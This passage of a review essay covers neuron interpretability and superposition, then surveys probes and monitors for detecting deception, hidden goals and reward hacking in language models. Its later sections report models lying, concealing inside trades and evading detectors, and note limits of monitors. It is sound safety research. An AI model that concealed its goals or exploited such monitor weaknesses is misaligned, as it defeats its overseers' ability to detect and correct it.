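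*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron made the word "John" more likely, which a description based only on its inputs would have missed.

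Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers can compare neurons in different layers. Facts were more spread out, since making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

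### Objections about data and size

These results depend on the text used to test the neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) argues that the purpose of interpretability is to explain and predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so it is not enough for descriptions to work well on familiar text. The blogger calls for tests on gibberish, "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt.

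The objection is fair, especially if the aim is to find hidden behaviour. A neuron could do one thing on ordinary text and another on inputs that almost never appear in the test set, and a description based on ordinary text would miss the second. However, the post proposes experiments without reporting any, so it does not show that neurons behave this way.

A second reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), does include measurements. It reports how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep active on a token for prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%. Within each family of ordinary models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Even if each of those neurons had a clear description, a person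 could not read all the descriptions to explain one token. This makes whole models hard to understand, but it does not refute the claim that individual neurons have one main job.

A possible compromise is that superposition occurs in one part of a transformer but not in another. The residual stream is the list of numbers that carries information between layers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition there, where there is much more need for compression. Linsefors doesn't expect it in the neurons inside the layers, which are the ones in this dispute, because interference would create too much noise.

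Linsefors's view would explain much of the conflicting evidence. The two compressed numbers in Elhage and colleagues' toy model do not pass through a ReLU until the network reads them out, so they resemble the residual stream more than a layer of neurons. The comparison between the number of tokens and the number of dimensions also concerns the residual stream, but the recent studies of readable neurons looked inside the layers. The view is still a prediction, but it fits the available results better than either the claim that superposition is everywhere or the claim that it is nowhere.

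### Weight decay

Evidence about how training choices affect superposition comes mostly from toy models and small networks, and for weight decay it comes only from a toy model. Liu, Liu and Gore used a version of Elhage and colleagues' network with 1,000 features, some much more common than others, and between 10 and 100 dimensions. They varied the decay from strongly positive to negative, where negative decay pulled each feature's vector towards a length of 1 instead of 0.

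With strong weight decay, the network stored roughly as many features as it had dimensions, generally including the common ones. With small or negative decay, it stored almost all the features, in overlapping directions. The network uses W twice, to compress a feature and then to rebuild it, so decay can remove weak features completely, as in the two-layer network described earlier. Rare features are the weakest because storing them reduces the error least.

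Strong weight decay therefore made the stored features easier to separate by discarding others. The discarded features added to the error, and among networks of the same width, those with more superposition had lower error. The cleaner representation would not help someone find a rare feature that the network had dropped.

Width also affects interference. If ν arrows of length 1 share m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least

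√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

For 1,000 features in 39 dimensions, this minimum overlap is about 0.16, or an angle of 81°. When there are many more features than dimensions, the squared overlap is at least about 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, so doubling the width can roughly halve the interference. Liu and colleagues found the same relationship between width and error in their toy model with strong superposition, and it matched the open language models they studied.

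The toy result does not show how much weight decay it would take to reduce superposition in a language model. Developers usually train them with some weight decay, so ordinary amounts evidently don't prevent superposition. Han, Bordt and colleagues did not test individual neurons, so their probe results don't settle the question.

### L1 penalties and chance collisions

An L1 penalty on activity encourages a network to represent each feature with a single neuron, which might make neurons more readable, but two features can still end up on the same neuron by chance, even when there are plenty of unused ones. *Incidental polysemanticity* shows how this happens in a toy model similar to Elhage and colleagues', but with more neurons than features.

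Before training, each feature has a small random connection to every neuron. Reducing the error strengthens a connection of size |w| in proportion to (1 − ‖W‖²)|w|, where ‖W‖ is the length of that feature's arrow. The L1 penalty weakens every connection by a fixed amount λ. Connections larger than

λ / (1 − ‖W‖²)

therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink. As the arrow approaches a length of 1, this threshold rises and eliminates more connections until one neuron represents the feature. The winner is usually the neuron that had the strongest connection at the start.

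With m neurons, the chance that two features start with the same strongest neuron is 1/m. Since n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the expected number of such pairs is about n²/(2m). In about half of them, the two features' connections to the shared neuron have opposite signs. The network can then keep both features on that neuron, because the ReLU at the output removes the wrong one. If the signs match, the features interfere, and at least one usually moves to another neuron.

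For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this predicts about five collisions and two or three polysemantic neurons. Experiments confirmed the general trend. Adding neurons reduces collisions slowly, and they remain likely until the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features, which is 10,000 in this example. By contrast, adding three dimensions to the five-feature model would eliminate its superposition.

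A later workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024), reports that noise in neurons' activity can also make neurons polysemantic by accident. On this account, penalties and noise can each have this effect even when having features share a neuron does not help the network perform its task.

These results hold only in toy models, and the collisions may depend on an artificial property of the data. Each training example contained exactly one feature, so two features that shared a neuron never appeared together. One commenter predicted that collisions would become much rarer, and might disappear, if features sometimes appeared together. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely appear together, but agreed that the question needed testing. They also acknowledged that developers don't often use L1 penalties on activity, so something else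 would have to cause the effect in modern networks.

### Dropout

Researchers have tested dropout in toy models and small networks, with seemingly contradictory results. *Superposition and Dropout* applied dropout to the two neurons into which Elhage and colleagues' toy model compresses five features. However rare the features became, the network never packed them more tightly than in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so it never stored all five. Each pair also lined up with a single neuron. If dropout switches off each neuron with probability q, a feature that relies on k neurons is undisturbed with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. At q = 0.15, this is 85% for one neuron and 44% for five.

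The network with dropout stored fewer features and performed worse. Its worse performance doesn't fully explain the difference, because a network without dropout, trained only until it reached the same performance, still had much more superposition. Dropout led to slightly more superposition only when features were common and differed in importance. In that case, the network kept weak traces of features that it would otherwise have ignored.

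Dropout can also favour spare copies of a feature, and Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, calculated how much such redundancy helps. They treat a network as a noisy channel that can carry an amount of information C. If dropout removes a fraction D of the neurons in each of N layers and the network has no redundancy, the amount that gets through is about

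C(1 − D)ᴺ

If the network stores information redundantly, so that each layer can correct the errors dropout caused in the one before, it can carry about C(1 − D) through all the layers. With a dropout rate D of 10% and 12 layers, that is 90% of C, compared with 28% without redundancy. Marshall and Kirchner found that information did not decay exponentially in a trained network with dropout. In image networks, more dropout also concentrated activity in fewer directions, as they expected if the networks were using redundancy.

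Bereska and colleagues measured how dropout affects the number of features. They trained small networks on three parity tasks of four bits each, then used a sparse autoencoder to divide the networks' activity into features. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activity, the effective number of features is

F = e^(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares of the activity count as 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, they count as about 1.2. The feature count fell steadily, by up to 50%, as the dropout rate rose, and accuracy fell too. The count fell sharply in narrow networks and less in wider ones.

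Bereska and colleagues suggest that these copies use up the available capacity, so the network drops less essential features. Dropout can therefore reduce superposition and still make neurons polysemantic. Suppose a layer of four neurons stores two features, with activity A + B in the first two neurons and A − B in the other two. All four neurons respond to both features, but the two features' directions are at right angles, so there is no superposition. Switching off any one neuron loses no information, because another has the same activity. Without dropout, the same layer could store four features with one neuron each, or more than four if they were rare enough.

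The toy model probably behaved differently because it had less spare room. With only two neurons for five features, it couldn't store copies, so relying on a single neuron was the best protection against dropout. A wide layer can store each feature several times. Dropout should therefore make a wide network's features easier to separate with linear probes, but not necessarily easier to find by inspecting neurons one at a time.

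The 50% figure also calls for caution because it reflects how active features are, not how much the network uses them. Lampinen and colleagues found that a network can rely on a hard feature that accounts for little of its activity. The effective number of features would give such a feature little weight, so a lower number may mean that some features account for less activity, not that the network has lost them. Developers also rarely use dropout when they first train large language models, so it probably has little effect on the neurons in the recent studies.

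### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers can also train a network specifically to be readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then connect to only a few others, which made it harder to spread a concept across many neurons. The models were small language models trained on Python code.

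To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a piece of text. For each task, they removed as much of the model as possible while keeping its error below a fixed level. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction error on the training data. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on its task, so the model depended on it.

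Some circuits were small enough to understand completely, such as the one for quotation marks, which had nine connections. One neuron detected any opening quotation mark, and another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then used the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit tracked whether one list was inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. The full model did make mistakes on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new mistake is much stronger evidence that they understood the circuit than a plausible description of its neurons would be. However, some of the neurons also had other roles elsewhere in the training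 data.

At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models with the same number of non-zero weights had smaller circuits and made better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and the researchers think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

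If Cammarata is right, ordinary training already produces mostly readable neurons, and there is less reason to accept this drawback. Sparse training would still have the advantage of simplifying the connections between neurons as well as the neurons themselves. It may also help researchers understand existing models. In preliminary work, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small modules that translate between their layers, so that researchers could study a computation in the sparse model and then test the explanation in the ordinary one.

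## Whether deception and goals can be read from a network's activity

A researcher could overlook an important feature even in a network with readable neurons, because the features that take up most of the activity are not always the ones that most affect behaviour. Tools for detecting deception may therefore have to find weak signals, and researchers would then have to check that those signals indicate deception.

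### Weak signals that a network still uses

The clearest evidence comes from the small networks in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. These networks learned an easy feature (the value of one of 32 input bits) and a hard one (the parity of four others). They learned both equally well, but the easy feature accounted for about ten times as much of the variation in their activity.

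The easy feature's share of the network's activity kept growing long after the network had learned it, particularly while the network was learning the hard feature. Rarity also reduced a feature's share, so a feature present in 10% of examples took up less of the activity than an equally difficult one present in half of them.

Variation grows with the square of a signal's size, so a tenfold gap in variation means the hard feature's signal was about a third as large as the easy one's. The network still depended on that signal. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answer about the hard feature on every test example, without changing its answer about the easy one, by pushing the activity along the hard feature's direction. This took a smaller push than reversing the answer about the easy feature. But when they kept only the two strongest directions in the activity, the network's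 answers about the easy feature were still all correct, while its answers about the hard one were no better than chance.

The researchers found similar gaps in transformers and image networks, with exceptions. Image networks with shortcut connections between layers represented shape more strongly than colour in one task, although they learned colour faster. No independent group seems to have repeated the original experiment. Lampinen and colleagues cite a compatible study by Fel and colleagues (2024), which shares two researchers with their own. In that study of a larger image classifier, simpler features tended to appear earlier in training and matter more to the network's decisions.

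An intention to mislead is plausibly both complex and rare. It depends on what information the model has, what the listener believes and what a false belief would achieve, and most conversations give a model no reason to mislead. A feature representing this intention could drive behaviour while accounting for little of the variation in the network's activity. A sparse autoencoder might miss it, because it is trained to reconstruct the activity with the smallest squared error, and leaving out a feature responsible for 5% of the variation adds about a tenth as much error as leaving out one responsible for 50%. Experiments that change the activity and observe the effect don't solve this problem, since researchers can only test features they have already found.

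This is an argument by analogy, because these experiments did not measure how much of a language model's activity an intention takes up. Some unwanted tendencies are easy to find. For example, Soligo, Turner and colleagues identified a direction for misbehaviour. But Lampinen and colleagues point out that a system can in principle compute entirely with encrypted data, so that nobody without the key could learn anything from its activity. This is very slow, which may be one reason networks don't work this way.

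### What a probe for deception measures

A linear probe avoids part of the problem because it learns from labelled examples. Researchers record a list of activity values h while a model gives honest and deceptive responses, then fit weights w and a constant b so that the score

s = w · h + b

is high for deceptive responses and low for honest ones. The signal does not have to be strong. Suppose E and H are each +1 or −1, and two units have activity 3E + H and 3E − H. H accounts for only a tenth of the variation, but subtracting the second unit from the first gives 2H exactly. Superposition makes this harder, since other features then interfere with the reading.

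The labels create a different problem, because the probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples. If the researchers produced every lie by instructing the model to lie, the probe might detect the instruction instead of the lie. The pictures of red squares had the same ambiguity, but here it affects the tool researchers use to inspect the network.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an ambiguity in probes trained to recognise true answers. Researchers sometimes train these probes using only conversations in which the model is supposed to tell the truth. In every example, the true answer is then also the answer the task requires, so the probe could be detecting either. When the task requires deception, the two are opposites, and a probe that detects the required answer will be systematically wrong. This could explain why some truth probes do worse than chance on deceptive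 models.

A probe's performance depends heavily on how researchers elicit the examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Training data and layer mattered much less. Probes matched to a particular type of deception could also potentially do considerably better than any single probe used for all types. A probe that scores well on one test may therefore be poor at detecting another kind of deception.

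### The best results

In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported some of the strongest results so far in *Telling FIBS*. Their probes detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false, whether or not it intends to mislead anyone. They trained the probes on 163,016 conversations. In most of these, the conversation itself showed whether a statement was false, as when a model misreported the result of a tool it had just used. Their most powerful probe was nonlinear, a small transformer that combined activity from six layers and many tokens.

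To monitor an agent, they inserted a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They then filled in "Yes" and "No" in turn and compared the probe's scores for the two answers. They tested this on agents given an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret side task as well.

Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen deceptive example a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. On a set of agent tasks called SHADE-Arena, the best probe scored 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On a second set, BashArena, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. The probes also took far less compute to run.

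In their most informative test, two models each denied having a goal that researchers had trained into only one of them, so only that model was lying. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and nothing in the text could show which denial was false. The probe distinguished the two models' transcripts with an AUROC of 0.995. This is good evidence that a model's activity can contain information about a trained goal that its answers do not reveal.

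### Where probes fail

Earlier detectors had done badly on this kind of lie. In *Did you lie?*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors on lies models told because of a prompt and lies they had learned in training. They first had to make sure that the trained models were lying, since a model trained to call the sky green might have come to believe it or might be repeating a learned response. The researchers found little evidence that existing models built for such tests held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

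They therefore trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs appeared in their written reasoning. One believed that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers. The three detectors that did not read the reasoning scored 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones, where 0.50 is chance. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. They also found a calibration error in a well-known earlier result for a probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Correcting the error lowered the probe's detection rate from at least 96% to 73.2%, with 1% of honest responses wrongly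 flagged.

Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes work well in the setting that Cooney and colleagues used. If so, the information was in the models' activity, but the earlier detectors could not extract it. The improvement probably comes from more varied training data and more powerful probes. It is uncertain whether the new probes will work on goals that a model acquires without anyone planting them.

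Two other studies also show that a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many lies. *AgentDecept* (2026) used probes to detect false statements by agents working under pressure. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separated lies that Llama models were instructed to tell from those they told spontaneously. The table compares these results with those of the hidden-goal test.

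| What the probe had to detect | AUROC | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Denials of a planted goal | 0.995 | 94%, with 3% false alarms |
| False statements by agents | 0.979 | 56.8%, with 2% false alarms |
| False statements by agents, stricter threshold | 0.979 | 18.9%, with 1% false alarms |
| Spontaneous lies, 8-billion-parameter Llama | 0.94 for all lies | 9% |
| Spontaneous lies, 70-billion-parameter Llama | 0.98 for all lies | 2% |

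The Llama detector separated instructed lies from honest answers almost perfectly. This raised its overall score and hid its failure on spontaneous lies, which are closer to what developers need to catch. For the agents, researchers set the false-alarm rate per turn, and agents take many turns. If errors on different turns were independent, a 2% rate would produce at least one false alarm in about a third of honest 20-turn conversations.

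The agent result is also limited because the agents were Gemini models, but the probe read the activity of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed their transcripts. The probe therefore measured how GLM-4.7-Flash represents another model's apparent dishonesty, and could not have detected anything that Gemini represented internally but did not show in its behaviour.

Role-play is another problem because a model playing a character with false beliefs may say false things without lying in the ordinary sense. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier linear probes on such characters and reports that some failed in this way and some relied on spurious correlations.

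### Deceptive output and deceptive mechanism

A probe that correctly detects a false statement does not show why the model made it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses experiments on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B to distinguish several explanations. The experiments did not involve probes, but they show which explanations someone interpreting a probe's reading would have to rule out.

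A false answer can be an honest mistake, or it can come from chance. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so it can give a false answer even when it rates the true one as more likely. In one test, models answered a yes-or-no question about a log they had read. When the sampling method left the false answer possible, about one response in five was false.

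Another experiment tested whether the chance to mislead someone affects what a model prefers to say. The model played a trading agent that had used inside information and had to report to a manager, Amy, who already knew about the tip in one version and did not in the other. When Amy did not know, the preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. This is evidence of a mechanism that responds to the listener's knowledge, as deception should. However, the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question, and with negative wording it was only 8 points in Gemma and 1 point in Qwen.

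The experiments did not show that the models had a deceptive aim of their own. Telling a model to attribute the trade to public analysis increased concealment more than giving it a goal and circumstances that would make concealment useful. The difference was about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. The models may have been following a strategy from the prompt or from their training data.

A stated goal also predicted behaviour poorly. In Gemma, telling the agent to maximise returns increased concealment by 12 points when concealment protected its gains, but still by 3 points when concealment would lose them. That comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that reading "maximise returns" from a model's activity might not be enough to predict what it will do.

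Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on agents instructed to carry out side tasks and on models that researchers had trained to have hidden goals. The probes detected knowing falsehoods in these cases, as intended, but this does not show that they would detect an intention to mislead. As Shkolnikov's test with Amy suggests, researchers could check this by keeping the false statement the same and changing only whether the listener already knows the truth. If the probe's score does not change, the probe is detecting the falsehood and not the intention.

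### Whether training choices change what probes can read

The most direct way to test how training affects whether deception can be read from a network's activity would be to train copies of one model with different regularisers or objectives, have them tell the same verified lies, and compare how well probes detect the lies. Existing studies cover parts of this comparison.

In Lampinen and colleagues' small networks, the easy feature dominated with every optimiser they tried without dropout. With moderate dropout and the Adam optimiser, the hard feature became slightly stronger than the easy one, but only after training fully converged. With SGD, the easy feature stayed dominant. Regularisers can therefore change how strongly a network represents a hard feature, though developers rarely train large models to full convergence. In language models, stronger weight decay made sentiment and topic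 easier for linear probes to separate, but those experiments did not test deception.

Evidence that training objectives affect what a probe reads is mixed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) in which a probe's score fell to 0.261, well below chance, after reinforcement learning that never trained the model against the probe. This suggests that an ordinary reward can change what a probe reads. But *The Truth Was Never Gone* itself found that an apparent difference between deception learned through reward and deception produced by instructions did not recur in other model families.

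*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) comes close to the right design. The researchers first checked that a customer-service model knew what a customer was owed, then tested whether it lied about this when a lie would save the company money. They also trained models with rewards for honesty, for the company's interests or for successful deception, and compared how often the models lied and how often the lies succeeded. They did not measure how well a probe could detect the lies. Adding probes to such an experiment would help separate the objective's effect on lying from its effect on detection.

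Training a model against a monitor's reading may also change what the monitor can read.

### Monitors in use

Developers already use internal activity to monitor their models. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), activation probes are the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews suspicious cases, further automated investigation and a human response. Because later layers can check the probes' warnings, those warnings don't have to be reliable enough to act on by themselves. But the later layers can't catch what the probes miss if they only receive cases the probes have flagged.

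Probes can target other unwanted behaviour, such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a grader. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and describes probes that detect it in real time.

Probes need labelled examples, so other methods try to describe a model's activity without them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from that description. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. It also helped AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Because the training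 rewards accurate rebuilding, the descriptions may favour features that account for much of the activity, as sparse autoencoders do.

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. The comparison helped auditors find behaviours that the retraining had hidden.

This practical work has become a higher priority than fully explaining how networks operate. Google DeepMind's team described this change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, and Anthropic's team did so a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the work is urgent partly because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate activity into text, but as of December 2026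 its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
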